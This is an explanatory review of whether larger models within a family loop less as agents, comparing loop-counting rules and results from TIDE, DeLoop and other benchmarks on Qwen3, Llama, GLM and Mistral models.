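# Does scaling model size reduce looping failures in language-model agents within a model family?

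## What a looping failure is and how it is counted

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to carry out a task by taking actions such as running commands, searching the web, clicking buttons or calling other software. It uses the result of each action to choose the next one. A looping failure occurs when the agent repeats an action, or a cycle of actions, without gaining new information or making progress. The program doesn't crash or show an error message, but most agents have a limit on steps, time or money, and each repeat leaves less for useful work.

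*TIDE* (2026), a study of seventeen models in five simulated environments, reported that larger models loop less than smaller ones from the same family and that very large models hardly loop. Whether this is true, and whether size is the reason, depends a good deal on what counts as a loop. Researchers have not settled on one definition, and the same run can count as looping under one of the two main measures but not the other.

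### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends its output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. Engineers call this cycle "the agent loop". Every agent that works properly runs it, so the term should not be confused with a looping failure.

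The harness is the program around the model that runs its actions and controls how much of the history the model receives. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one request. Codex therefore replaces a long history with a shorter substitute once the text passes a threshold. This context compression matters for loops because the model can find out what it has already tried mainly from the history.

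Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for example, has about 8 billion. A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Qwen3. Its members differ in size, but they may also differ in architecture, training data and training recipe, which can make it hard to attribute a difference in their behavior to size alone.

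A dense model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or part of a word). A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it has two sizes, total and active. The name Qwen3-30B-A3B means that the model has about 30 billion parameters in total and uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

Post-training means all the training that follows the initial training on text. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses; distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one; and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. Two models of equal size can behave very differently after post-training.

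A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. This is the same as sampling at temperature zero; a higher temperature gives less likely tokens more of a chance. With greedy decoding, the same input produces the same output, but this does not necessarily make an agent loop, because its history grows by one call and one result before each new choice.

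### Loops, retries and bugs

Repeating an action is often the right thing to do. An agent should rerun a test after editing the code, and it may have to check twice whether a download has finished. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates productive cycles, in which each pass makes progress, from bad cycles, in which the agent repeats itself without gaining anything.

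That distinction is hard to automate because a program cannot measure progress directly from logs. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether a repeated call returned anything new. It counts a call to the same tool with the same arguments as a looping action only if the observation is also the same.

The team ran Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tool-use tasks, with a harness that compressed the history. About 25% of the agent's steps were looping actions, and another 11% were repeated calls that returned something new. A rule that ignored results would have counted both as looping, and three in ten of the steps it flagged would have been false positives by the team's definition.

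Qwen3-8B's behavior partly reflects the difference between a useless repeat and a reasonable retry. At 150 points where a repeat would bring nothing new, it repeated the call in 16.5% of samples when its history still held the earlier result. At 80 points where the same call had earlier returned something different, so that trying again made sense, it repeated the call in 51.7% of samples.

Still, an agent can observe something new without making progress. On runs with the full history, Chen and colleagues compared the odds of failure in tasks with and without each kind of repeat. The odds were about 1.6 times as high in tasks with exact loops, and twice as high in tasks with repeats that returned something new, which the team labels productive. Hard tasks may call for more checking, but this comparison can't establish that. The result does mean that distinguishing loops from retries doesn't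 separate harmful behavior from harmless behavior. The rule can also count sensible behavior as looping, such as when an agent checks on a slow job and reads "still running" twice.

"Looping" also refers to a different phenomenon, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if some sequence of 30 consecutive text units appears in it at least 20 times. In one of their examples, a small model, OpenThinker-3 1.5B, works on a competition problem about pairing letters into words. It first derives the same fact repeatedly in different words, then later starts repeating a single statement and never moves on.

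All of this happens within a single output, without feedback from a tool or environment. An agent's loop spans many outputs, each of which may contain fluent, seemingly new reasoning but end in the same useless tool call. The two kinds of failure may well share causes, but a finding about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

Bugs in the harness can also cause repetition, and in these cases the model may not be at fault. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for feedback paths that can run without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. One of them, in a project called bisheng, calls the model again for as long as the model keeps requesting tools. Each pass adds to the history, and the code sets no maximum number of calls or time limit. The team excludes cases in which an agent makes no progress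 but nothing in the code shows this. That exclusion is a good way to separate program faults, such as a missing limit, from model failures, such as choosing the same useless action again.

Some cases are hard to classify because a bug in the harness can make a model repeat itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces forgetful and repetitive behavior in the company's coding agent to a harness change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour idle. A bug made the harness delete it at every turn for the rest of the session, so the model had less and less record of why it had done what it did. A log of such a session would look like a looping model, although the problem was fixed in the software.

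Context compression causes a milder form of the same problem. The harness deliberately discards detail, and the model may then repeat a call that its summary no longer shows clearly. Chen and colleagues count the repeat as a loop whether or not the earlier call was still in view. This is tolerable when comparing model sizes if every model runs in the same harness with the same limits. If the models run in different products, the loop count alone cannot show whether the model or the harness caused the loops. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) uses a script to find runs with repeated actions by matching text, then, as a precaution, has people check that a malfunctioning website did not cause the repeats.

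### The Loop Ratio

*TIDE* treats a run as a path through the states of an environment. The agent is in some state, takes an action and arrives in a next state, which may be the one it just left. Write s for states and a for actions. A cycle is a stretch of the path that ends in the state where it began:

lᵢⱼ = [sᵢ, aᵢ, …, aⱼ₋₁, sⱼ], with i < j and sᵢ = sⱼ

No state may occur twice inside the stretch, so a long cycle cannot contain a shorter one. An action that leaves the state unchanged is a cycle of length one.

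A cycle alone is no failure. An agent that opens a drawer, finds it empty and shuts it again is back where it was, but it now knows that the drawer is empty. *TIDE* therefore counts a cycle as a loop only when it begins exactly where the previous cycle ended and matches it in every state and every action. The Loop Ratio is the share of all actions that fall in such loops:

Loop Ratio = (sum of the lengths j − i of all loops) ÷ (total number of actions)

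Both sums run over the whole set of runs, so a long run weighs more than a short one.

Suppose an agent on a grid has a wall to its right. It presses "right" three times without moving, then presses "up" and moves. Its states are A, A, A, A, B. Each press against the wall is a cycle of length one. The first press doesn't count as a loop action because it has no earlier cycle to repeat, but the second and third do because each repeats the press before it. Two of the four actions are loop actions, so the Loop Ratio is 50%.

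The formula and the pseudocode printed in *TIDE* give different counts when an agent moves back and forth between two squares. Suppose the agent goes left, right, left, right. The formula counts the last two actions because the second left-right pair repeats the first. The pseudocode misses this repeat because it stores only the latest cycle, and after the third move the overlapping right-left cycle replaces the first left-right cycle. If the published figures come from code that follows the pseudocode, they leave out this common way of getting stuck.

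### The loop rate

Chen and colleagues work with calls and observations and need no notion of state. Each step has a signature, made of the tool call and the observation that came back:

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

Here aₜ is the call at step t, oₜ is the observation, and κ tidies up the call so that extra spaces or a different order of arguments make no difference. A step is a looping action if its signature has occurred at any earlier step of the run, that is, if xₜ = xᵢ for some i < t. A run with at least one looping action is a looping run, and:

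Loop rate = (number of looping runs) ÷ (number of runs)

The run of the agent at the wall also counts as looping under this rule, because the second press returns the same picture of the grid as the first. Ten presses would count no more than two presses do.

The rules come apart when the repeat arrives late. In one of the team's recorded runs, Qwen3-8B has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for the next unmarked server and gets the position (3,0). It does other useful work. Then it issues the identical search, gets (3,0) again, and searches once more before it finally marks the server, which is what the search had been waiting for. A simplified version has five calls:

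| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search from (3,0) | Unmarked server at (3,0) |
| 2 | Inspect (5,2) | Online |
| 3 | Mark (5,2) | Done |
| 4 | Search from (3,0) | Unmarked server at (3,0) |
| 5 | Mark (3,0) | Done |

Step 4 makes the same call as step 1 and gets the same result, so the run counts as looping under the loop rate. Its Loop Ratio is zero because no cycle repeats the one directly before it. Each search leaves the grid unchanged and so forms a cycle of length one, but other actions come between the two searches, and the grid has changed by the second.

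Other projects draw the line elsewhere. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), a study of when a looping agent should get help, counts a repeated step only from the third time that the agent takes the same action in the same state. OpenHands, a widely used coding harness, is stricter still. By the account in *DeLoop*, it declares an agent stuck when the same action has returned the same observation four times in a row. Applied to the two short runs, the four rules give these results:

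| Rule | Wall run | Search run |
|---|---|---|
| Loop Ratio (*TIDE*) | 50% of actions | 0% of actions |
| Loop rate (Chen and colleagues) | Looping | Looping |
| Third execution onward (*Stop Going in Circles*) | 25% of actions | 0% of actions |
| Four in a row (OpenHands) | Not stuck | Not stuck |

The stricter rules tolerate some repetition because an agent can repeat steps and still succeed, though how often it does depends on the task. *Stop Going in Circles* found repeated steps in 44 of 134 household tasks in the simulator ALFWorld, and 14 of those 44 runs still succeeded. Its agent also repeated itself in 64 of 100 map-reading tasks, but only 3 of those 64 runs recovered.

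### Why the numbers do not compare across studies

The Loop Ratio is a share of actions and the loop rate is a share of runs, so neither can be calculated from the other. Suppose nine of ten runs finish in ten actions each without any repeat, while the tenth makes five useful moves and then pushes against a wall until it reaches a limit of 60 actions. In that run, 54 of the 55 pushes count, so the Loop Ratio is 54 out of 150, or 36%, and the loop rate is 10%. If ten other runs each repeat one old call once, after other work, the loop rate is 100% and the Loop Ratio is zero.

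The same gap appears in real logs. Chen and colleagues counted loops by task and by action in the same CodeGym runs of Qwen3-8B with full history. Exact loops appeared in 28.6% of tasks and made up 6.6% of actions. Compressing the history roughly doubled the share of tasks with a loop and nearly quadrupled the share of looping actions, so relative changes also depend on the unit. A loop rate of 29% in one study and a Loop Ratio of 7% in another could therefore describe the same agent, and comparing them directly could wrongly suggest that the second agent is four times as reliable.

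The studies also use different decoding settings. *TIDE* samples at temperature 0.7, while the main runs in *DeLoop* use greedy decoding. Their environments offer different actions, and an agent with four arrow keys has fewer ways to vary a mistake than one that writes its own search queries. Within *DeLoop*, the CodeGym results follow the rule above, but the results for four other environments, including ALFWorld, use the repeat detector that came with each environment. Loop rates of 55% on ALFWorld and 57% on CodeGym were therefore measured differently.

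Comparisons between models are more reliable within a study than across studies, as long as the rule for counting loops, the harness, the tasks and the step limit are the same for every model. Across studies, one can compare only whether the larger model loops less under each team's own rule.

### Repeats in other words

Both measures depend on exact matching. *TIDE* counts two states or two actions as the same in its five text environments only if their text is identical. For agents that work from screenshots, it compares numerical summaries of the images and requires a similarity of 0.999. Chen and colleagues ignore differences in spacing and argument order, but require observations to match byte for byte. If an agent searches a shop for "red shoes size 9", then "size 9 red shoes", then "shoes, red, 9", and gets the same useless page each time, neither measure registers the repetition.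 The loop rate would also miss identical calls to a tool that stamps the current time on its output.

Loosening the standard rule's match on calls catches far more repetition than loosening its match on observations. When Chen and colleagues searched one set of logs for loops that could serve as training examples, the standard rule found 9,403, and accepting observations that were 90% similar raised the number only to 10,265. The team also counted near-duplicates, which they defined as calls to the same tool with different arguments, where either the result is identical or the arguments differ only slightly. With full history, these made up 46.7% of Qwen3-8B's actions, seven times the share of exact loops.

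Most of those near-duplicates were probably legitimate steps in the task. They occurred more often in tasks the agent solved than in tasks it failed, as expected if an agent checks neighboring cells of a grid one by one. The exact rule therefore misses reworded loops, while a loose rule mostly counts ordinary exploration.

George and colleagues measured this trade-off against labels that involved human judgment. They collected 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant, of which only 57 contained a bad cycle, and scored several detectors by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. A detector of repeated call sequences scored 0.45. One that looked for similar outputs scored 0.28, partly because price tables for different companies look much alike. Requiring both signs raised the score to 0.72, though nearly four in ten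 alarms were still false. The team chose the thresholds that scored best on these same runs, so the score would probably be lower on new ones.

Engineers building a safeguard choose a point on this scale to suit their purpose. The terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares the tool names and arguments of its last 20 calls but not the results. This is fast and takes little compute, but it cannot distinguish a loop from repeated checks on a slow job. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) uses one detector for exact duplicates and others for recurring patterns, including behavior that repeats only approximately. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), once an agent has submitted three or more answers in a row with no other work in between, a second language model compares them. If it judges them equivalent in meaning,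 the harness ends the run. This catches paraphrased answers, but the count then depends on the second model's judgment.

The blind spot could matter a good deal when comparing models of different sizes. A larger model may vary the wording of its failed attempts more than a smaller one, which would lower its Loop Ratio and loop rate even if it wasted just as many steps. Chen and colleagues counted near-duplicates only for Qwen3-8B, so we can't tell from their data whether this happens as models grow.

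### Longer runs give more chances to loop

The loop rate asks for at least one repeat, so it climbs with the length of a run even if the agent's habits stay the same. Suppose that every step carries the same independent chance h of being a looping action. A run of T steps then contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

With h at 3%, a 5-step run loops 14% of the time and a 20-step run loops 46% of the time. Real agents do worse than this simple model because each new step has more earlier calls to duplicate, and in the CodeGym runs the risk per step rises as a run goes on.

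The Loop Ratio avoids this effect because it divides by the number of actions, but it still depends on run length. An agent that never escapes a loop keeps adding loop actions until the harness stops it, so the ratio depends on the action limit. In the imagined set of ten runs, lowering the limit from 60 actions to 15 would cut the Loop Ratio from 36% to about 9%, while the loop rate would stay at 10%. *TIDE* evaluates its agents over horizons ranging from 15 turns in the shopping environment WebShop to 60 in ALFWorld.

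This matters when comparing model sizes because a more capable model often finishes sooner. If a large model solves a task in 6 steps and a small one takes 20, the large one will have the lower loop rate even if both are equally likely to repeat themselves at any given step. The reduction is real and saves money, but it would reflect skill at the task more than resistance to loops.

Chen and colleagues faced the same problem when their training method shortened the agent's runs, and they checked it in two ways. They computed the share of looping actions at a given step among the runs that reached it, and they compared loop rates among runs of similar length. Researchers studying model size can do both checks with their existing logs.

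## Benchmark comparisons of smaller and larger models

In *TIDE*, the larger model had the lower Loop Ratio in 22 of 25 same-family comparisons across five environments. This pattern is strong but comes from only eight models. A later study of two other models found that the larger one looped far more in one of those environments.

### The environments and the models

| Environment | Tasks | What the agent does | Turns evaluated |
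|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 100 | Rearranges stacks of blocks with an arm that holds one block at a time | 20 |
| FrozenLake | 100 | Moves up, down, left or right across a grid to a target, avoiding holes | 30 |
| Sudoku | 100 | Fills in the empty cells of a number puzzle | 20 |
| ALFWorld | 140 | Does household jobs in a text simulation, such as cleaning or heating an object | 60 |
| WebShop | 500 | Searches a simulated online shop and buys a product that fits a request | 15 |

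In BlocksWorld, FrozenLake and Sudoku, the agent sees the whole puzzle, so it could plan the full solution before its first move. In ALFWorld and WebShop, it has to gather information as it goes, by opening cupboards or product pages. Loops can therefore take different forms. A BlocksWorld agent might keep trying to lift a block that has another on top of it, which the rules forbid, while a WebShop agent might keep switching between the same two pages.

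The prompt includes an example run, and the model writes a short analysis before each action and can end the run by choosing "stop". The WebShop prompt also includes advice against wandering, such as to almost never page forward more than twice and to buy the first product in sight when fewer than three actions remain. The WebShop figures therefore measure looping under fairly heavy guidance.

Ten of the seventeen entries in the study form five small-large pairs. Two of these pairs use the same Qwen3 models, once in instruct mode and once in thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The other three pairs come from Meta's Llama, Zhipu's GLM and Mistral. The models in each pair differ in training as well as size, and the Qwen3 models also differ in architecture.

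### The 25 comparisons

Each cell gives the Loop Ratio in percent, first for the smaller model and then for the larger. Bold marks a rise.

| Pair | BlocksWorld | FrozenLake | Sudoku | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B and 30B-A3B, instruct | 15.8 → 1.0 | **32.0 → 37.7** | 22.5 → 4.2 | **0.3 → 0.5** | 36.7 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3 4B and 30B-A3B, thinking | 28.5 → 2.0 | 9.8 → 5.3 | 34.3 → 2.2 | 4.4 → 1.3 | 4.5 → 0.7 |
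| Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | 3.2 → 0.0 | **5.4 → 9.5** | 14.7 → 2.7 | 0.9 → 0.0 | 2.1 → 1.6 |
| GLM-4 9B and 32B | 7.6 → 1.2 | 16.7 → 5.1 | 9.5 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B and Ministral 3 14B | 51.0 → 6.0 | 63.3 → 4.3 | 15.7 → 6.9 | 10.4 → 2.7 | 17.5 → 4.0 |

The ratio drops by at least half in 19 of the 22 cases where it falls. In BlocksWorld, the average over the five pairs goes from 21% to 2%. ALFWorld provides little evidence either way, because four of the five smaller models already spent less than 5% of their actions in loops there.

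The larger model also solved more tasks in all 25 comparisons, including the three where it looped more. Because size and skill at the task rise together, the table alone can't show which of them is associated with fewer loops.

### The three exceptions

*TIDE* reports that the larger model's ratio is "consistently" and significantly lower. However, the ratio is higher for the larger model in three cases, and the study reports no significance test for the differences.

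The rise in ALFWorld is too small to matter. Even if all 140 runs had lasted 60 turns, a rise of 0.2 percentage points would be about 17 actions, fewer than a single stuck run can produce.

One possible explanation for the two rises in FrozenLake is that weak agents don't survive long enough to loop. In the usual version of the game, stepping into a hole ends the run, so an agent that does this on its third move adds only three actions to the total and has little chance to repeat itself. A better agent may avoid the holes but fail to find a way to the target, then move back and forth until it reaches the step limit. This would give it a higher Loop Ratio despite its greater skill.

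Whether this could happen depends on the rules, and the published description of them is unclear. The team took its version of the game from RAGEN, an open-source project for training agents, and describes the task as avoiding holes. However, the prompt defines the letter O on the map as "wall" and includes no symbol for a hole and no rule that a hole ends the run. If the O squares are really holes, a model that treats them as walls, as the prompt does, may end its run by moving into one. If they are walls, they cannot end a run early, and repeatedly bumping into one is a clear example of a loop.

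The success rates fit the explanation for Llama. The 8B model reached the target in 12% of tasks and the 70B model in 44%, so the smaller model could well have had many short, failed runs. It could also have given up early by choosing "stop", which would lower its Loop Ratio in the same way. Checking the lengths of the failed runs would confirm or rule out short runs as the explanation.

The explanation doesn't work for Qwen3 in instruct mode. The two models had nearly the same success rate, 59% and 61%, so the smaller one had few extra failures that could have ended early. Its high Loop Ratio also implies that many of its failed runs were long. *TIDE* reports an efficiency score, the share of tasks solved so far averaged over the evaluation window. Together with the final success rate, this score implies that the 4B model's successful runs took about seven turns each, or about 410 actions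 in total. If its 41 failed runs had each ended in a hole after five turns, they would have added only about 205 actions. Loops could then hardly have made up 32% of all actions unless the successful runs also contained many of them.

Mistral 7B, another counterexample, solved 6% of the FrozenLake tasks, fewer than any other model, yet 63.3% of its actions were loop actions. The holes did not stop this weak agent from looping at length. Early deaths may explain the Llama exception, but they are not a general feature of weak models in this environment.

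With thinking mode on, the larger Qwen3 model looped less on FrozenLake, where the ratio fell from 9.8% to 5.3% between the same two models. The reversal of the trend on FrozenLake therefore depended on the model's reasoning setting.

### Agents that work from screenshots

The team also applied its measure to existing logs of agents that operate phones and computers by looking at the screen. One family, ByteDance's UI-TARS, appears in these logs at two sizes, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. On AndroidWorld, a set of everyday phone tasks, the Loop Ratio was 44.8% for the smaller model and 16.9% for the larger. On OSWorld, which covers desktop programs, it was 21.3% and 16.1%, respectively.

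Both differences go in the expected direction, but the second is modest for a tenfold increase in parameters. Clicks, which made up 57% of the smaller model's loop actions on OSWorld and 51% of the larger model's, may be part of the reason. *TIDE* attributes such loops to poor grounding, meaning that the agent fails to locate the item it wants on the screen. An agent that chooses the right button but clicks beside it sees an unchanged screen and may click there again, and better planning wouldn't correct the misplaced click.

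The comparison is also less direct than it looks, because the 7B model is from version 1.5 of UI-TARS and the 72B model is from the original release.

### How much five pairs can establish

The 25 comparisons in text environments are not independent, because the same eight models are used throughout. If they were independent and size made no difference, 22 or more falls in looping would occur by chance about once in 13,000 tries. To judge whether a larger model from some other family would also loop less, it makes more sense to count each family once, by its average over the environments. That average fell in all four families, which would happen by chance once in 16 tries if size made no difference.

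Some of the differences may also be noise. The study gives no confidence intervals for the Loop Ratio, and it samples with some randomness, so a second run of the same task could go differently. Its success rates all correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which suggests that the team ran each task once. Loop actions also tend to come in bunches. In BlocksWorld, Llama 8B's ratio of 3.2% is at most 64 actions over 100 runs of 20 turns, and four stuck runs could produce all of them. The Mistral pair's drop from 51.0% to 6.0% is far too large to be this kind of noise, but Llama's drop from 2.1% to 1.6% in WebShop might not reappear in a second run.

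With only two sizes per family, the comparisons show whether looping rises or falls with model size, but not the shape of the trend. A steady decline, a sudden drop at some threshold and a decline followed by a rise could all produce the same two points. Larger increases in model size also don't consistently come with larger reductions in looping. Mistral's pair has the smallest increase, from 7 to 14 billion parameters, but the largest reductions in BlocksWorld and FrozenLake. Llama's larger model has almost nine times as many parameters as its smaller one, but the smaller one already looped little.

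Looping rates differ as much between families as within them. Among three of the smaller models, each with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, the Loop Ratio in BlocksWorld was 3.2% for Llama, 7.6% for GLM and 51.0% for Mistral. Predicting how often one of these agents loops would therefore require knowing its family as well as its size.

### A reversal in WebShop

Few other studies from 2025 and 2026 report action loops at several sizes of one family. Chen and colleagues do so for Qwen3 in long tool-use runs, and the next section covers their study. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found that on command-line tasks, two 9B models repeated steps in a larger share of their failed runs than the much larger GLM-5.2 did, but the 9B models come from a different family.

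*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest counterexample to a simple size effect. It compared two dense models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in two environments, Grid and, again, WebShop. In Grid, the agent has 24 moves to cross a five-by-five map. It sees only the four squares next to it but keeps a record of what it has seen. In WebShop, the agent has a limit of 15 steps. The study used 1,400 maps and 1,502 shopping tasks, many more than *TIDE* used.

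Luo and colleagues count a run as looping if it contains the pattern A, B, A, B at least once, such as left, right, left, right. The pseudocode in *TIDE* misses this back-and-forth movement, so the two studies may partly be counting different behavior.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: runs with a loop | 81.2% | 41.6% |
| Grid: success | 12.6% | 58.1% |
| WebShop: runs with a loop | 8.9% | 29.4% |
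| WebShop: average reward, from 0 to 1 | 0.509 | 0.293 |

The larger model looped in half as many runs as the smaller one in Grid, but in more than three times as many in WebShop. With about 1,500 tasks, the margin of error on the WebShop difference is roughly three percentage points, so the choice of tasks can't explain the 20-point rise.

Run length doesn't explain the difference either. The 32B model's runs averaged 7.0 steps, barely more than the smaller model's 6.6, although it often browsed for a long time before buying, which the team notes could leave it without a purchase when the steps ran out. Doubling the limit to 30 steps also left the results for the two Qwen models almost unchanged, with loops in 9.5% and 30.0% of runs. The longer limit mattered much more for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which the team also tested and whose share rose from 36.3% to 53.3%.

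The larger Qwen2.5 model looped less on Grid, where it performed better than the smaller model, and more on WebShop, where it performed worse. This suggests that skill at the particular task, rather than size itself, reduces looping, though larger models are usually more skilled. *TIDE* could not separate the effects of skill and size because the larger model performed better in every comparison. Its FrozenLake exceptions show that skill doesn't fully explain looping either.

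Luo and colleagues also trained a linear formula to reconstruct the map in Grid from a model's internal activity. It recovered all 25 squares correctly in about 80% of cases for the 7B model and 79% for the 32B model, so the smaller model seems to have encoded the obstacles just as well. A second formula estimated how far each possible move would leave the agent from the target. At 58.3% of the decision points, this formula identified the best move but the 7B model chose a worse one, compared with 34.2% for the 32B model.

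On this evidence, the larger model had much the same information about the map as the smaller one but acted on it more often. However, such formulas show only that the information is present somewhere in the network, and it may be in a form that the model can't easily use when it chooses a move.

### More sizes, looser counts

*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested the Qwen3, Llama and GLM instruct pairs on longer tasks with hidden rules. Its team overlaps with *TIDE*'s and uses a similar loop ratio. In one environment, the agent has up to 200 steps to turn on a set of lights, each of which responds only when certain others are on or off. If the condition isn't met, the agent gets a failure message with no explanation, and some agents then try the same switch repeatedly.

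Models with higher loop ratios solved fewer of these tasks, but larger models did not always solve more. Average success with the lights rose from 0% for the smaller model to 11.7% for the larger one in the Qwen3 pair, and from 0% to 14.2% in the GLM pair, but was 6.7% for both Llama models. The link between loops and success across models therefore only indirectly supports a link between loops and size.

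Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, tested families at up to four sizes. The agent starts on one Wikipedia page and has 30 steps to reach another by following links. At each step it sees the titles of up to 50 links and a list of the pages it has visited. The difficulty depends on the shortest possible route, which is three or four links in easy games, five or six in medium ones and seven or eight in hard ones. Success rose with size in easy and medium games:

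| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 3B | 47.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5% | 39.3% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.5% | 22.7% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 8B | 42.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 65.0% | 10.7% | 0.0% |

The team counts a game as looping if the agent visits any page more than once. Across models, the success rate was about one percentage point lower for each additional percentage point of games with a loop (slope −1.02, 95% confidence interval −1.13 to −0.91). If the families in the table follow this trend, their larger models revisited pages in far fewer of the easy games.

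But the rules of the game could produce such a slope almost by themselves. An agent that hasn't found its target after 30 clicks has very probably revisited a page, while one that finds it in five clicks probably hasn't. Llama 70B's results in medium games fit this explanation. It revisited a page in 73% of games and won 17% of those, or 12% of all games. Its overall success rate was 39%, so it must have won practically all of the 27% of games without a revisit. Loops counted this way overlap so heavily with failure that they cannot show whether a larger model is less likely to repeat itself once it has gone wrong.

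In the hard games, nearly every model revisited pages more than 80% of the time, regardless of size. Few could find the target, and most looped until they ran out of steps.

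## Long tool-use runs with three sizes of Qwen3

Chen and colleagues tested three dense models of the same generation, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, whereas *TIDE* covered two sizes per family. The loop rate fell steadily with size when the harness replaced older history with summaries, with most of the decline between 8B and 14B, but not when the models saw the full history.

### The tasks and the harness

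The 300 test tasks come from CodeGym, which Du, Gong and colleagues built from programming problems (*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, 2025). The model has to carry out the steps by calling tools instead of writing a program, and part of the input stays hidden until a tool call reveals it.

In one of the team's examples, the agent has to find the number closest to 8 in a sorted list of five numbers. One tool returns the length of the list and the target, another returns the number at a given position, and a third submits the answer. The agent looks up positions 2, 0 and 1, gets 9, 2 and 5, and submits 9. The environment marks the answer right or wrong. The list never changes, so looking up the same position twice gives no new information. In other tasks, some tools change the environment, for example by marking a server as visited, so repeating an identical search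 can return a new result.

Chen and colleagues limited the agent to 30 rounds per task, where a round is one turn of the model. That may be too few for some tasks. Du and colleagues kept only training tasks whose reference solution needed 10 to 256 tool calls, with an average of 44. If the test tasks are similar, an agent often has to find a shortcut or guess. Still, the average run lasted only 12 to 15 steps, so many agents must have submitted an answer well before the limit.

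All three models used greedy decoding. In the compressed setting, the harness compresses the history whenever its estimated length exceeds 4,096 tokens. It keeps the instructions, the task description and the latest six messages unchanged, and replaces the rest with a summary. Each model writes its own summaries, following an instruction to keep exact values, results and the actions it has executed. With Qwen3-8B, the harness compressed the history at least once in 96.6% of runs.

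### Two settings, two trends

| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, compressed | Success, full history | Success, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% | 31.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% | 54.0% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% | 46.7% | 37.7% |

Some of these differences could be due to the choice of tasks. A loop rate p measured on n tasks has a standard error of about

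√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 300 tasks, the standard errors of the rates in the table are between 2.5 and 2.9 percentage points. The 95% margin for the difference between two models is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

| Change in loop rate | Full history | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 8B to 14B | +4.3 points | −14.4 points |
| 14B to 32B | −7.3 points | −4.4 points |
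| 8B to 32B | −3.0 points | −18.8 points |
| Approximate 95% margin | 7.3 points | 7.9 points |

With full history, the looping rates of the 8B and 32B models are too close to tell apart, although the 32B model has four times as many parameters. Only the drop from 14B to 32B reaches the margin, and only just. With compression, the 8B model clearly loops more than either larger model, but the further drop from 14B to 32B is within the margin. The evidence for the steady decline therefore comes mainly from the smallest model's high rate.

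These margins are calculated as if each model ran its own random set of tasks, but all the models ran the same 300. A task that makes one model likely to loop probably does the same to the others, which makes the real margins smaller. With a correlation of 0.3 between two models' results, the margins would shrink by about a sixth, and the full-history drop from 14B to 32B would exceed its margin. The 4-point differences would need a correlation of roughly 0.7 to exceed theirs. A proper test would count the tasks on which only one of the two models looped, which requires the results for each task.

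Noise between runs is a smaller concern. The 8B figures average three runs, and a second run of the 32B model with full history gave a loop rate of 25.0% instead of 26.0%. Greedy decoding doesn't remove this noise entirely, because processing many requests together on a server can cause tiny numerical differences that change which token ranks first. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, found that 27 of 485 coding tasks had different outcomes in two greedy runs. If loops changed that often, about 17 of the 300 CodeGym tasks would switch between runs, but switches in opposite directions would mostly cancel, so the loop rate would typically shift by one or two percentage points.

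Run length explains little of the trend under compression. The three models averaged 15.0, 15.3 and 13.5 steps, from smallest to largest. If the chance of a loop were the same at every step, the 32B model would have looped in about 42% of runs had they been as long as the 8B model's. Its shorter runs therefore account for only about 3 of the 19 percentage points between the two models. Run lengths can differ much more between model sizes. In Bellam's study, agents search a code repository for the functions that need changing. With basic search tools, Qwen3-8B averaged 16.2 steps and Qwen3-32B only 5.1, which would have given the larger model far fewer chances to loop.

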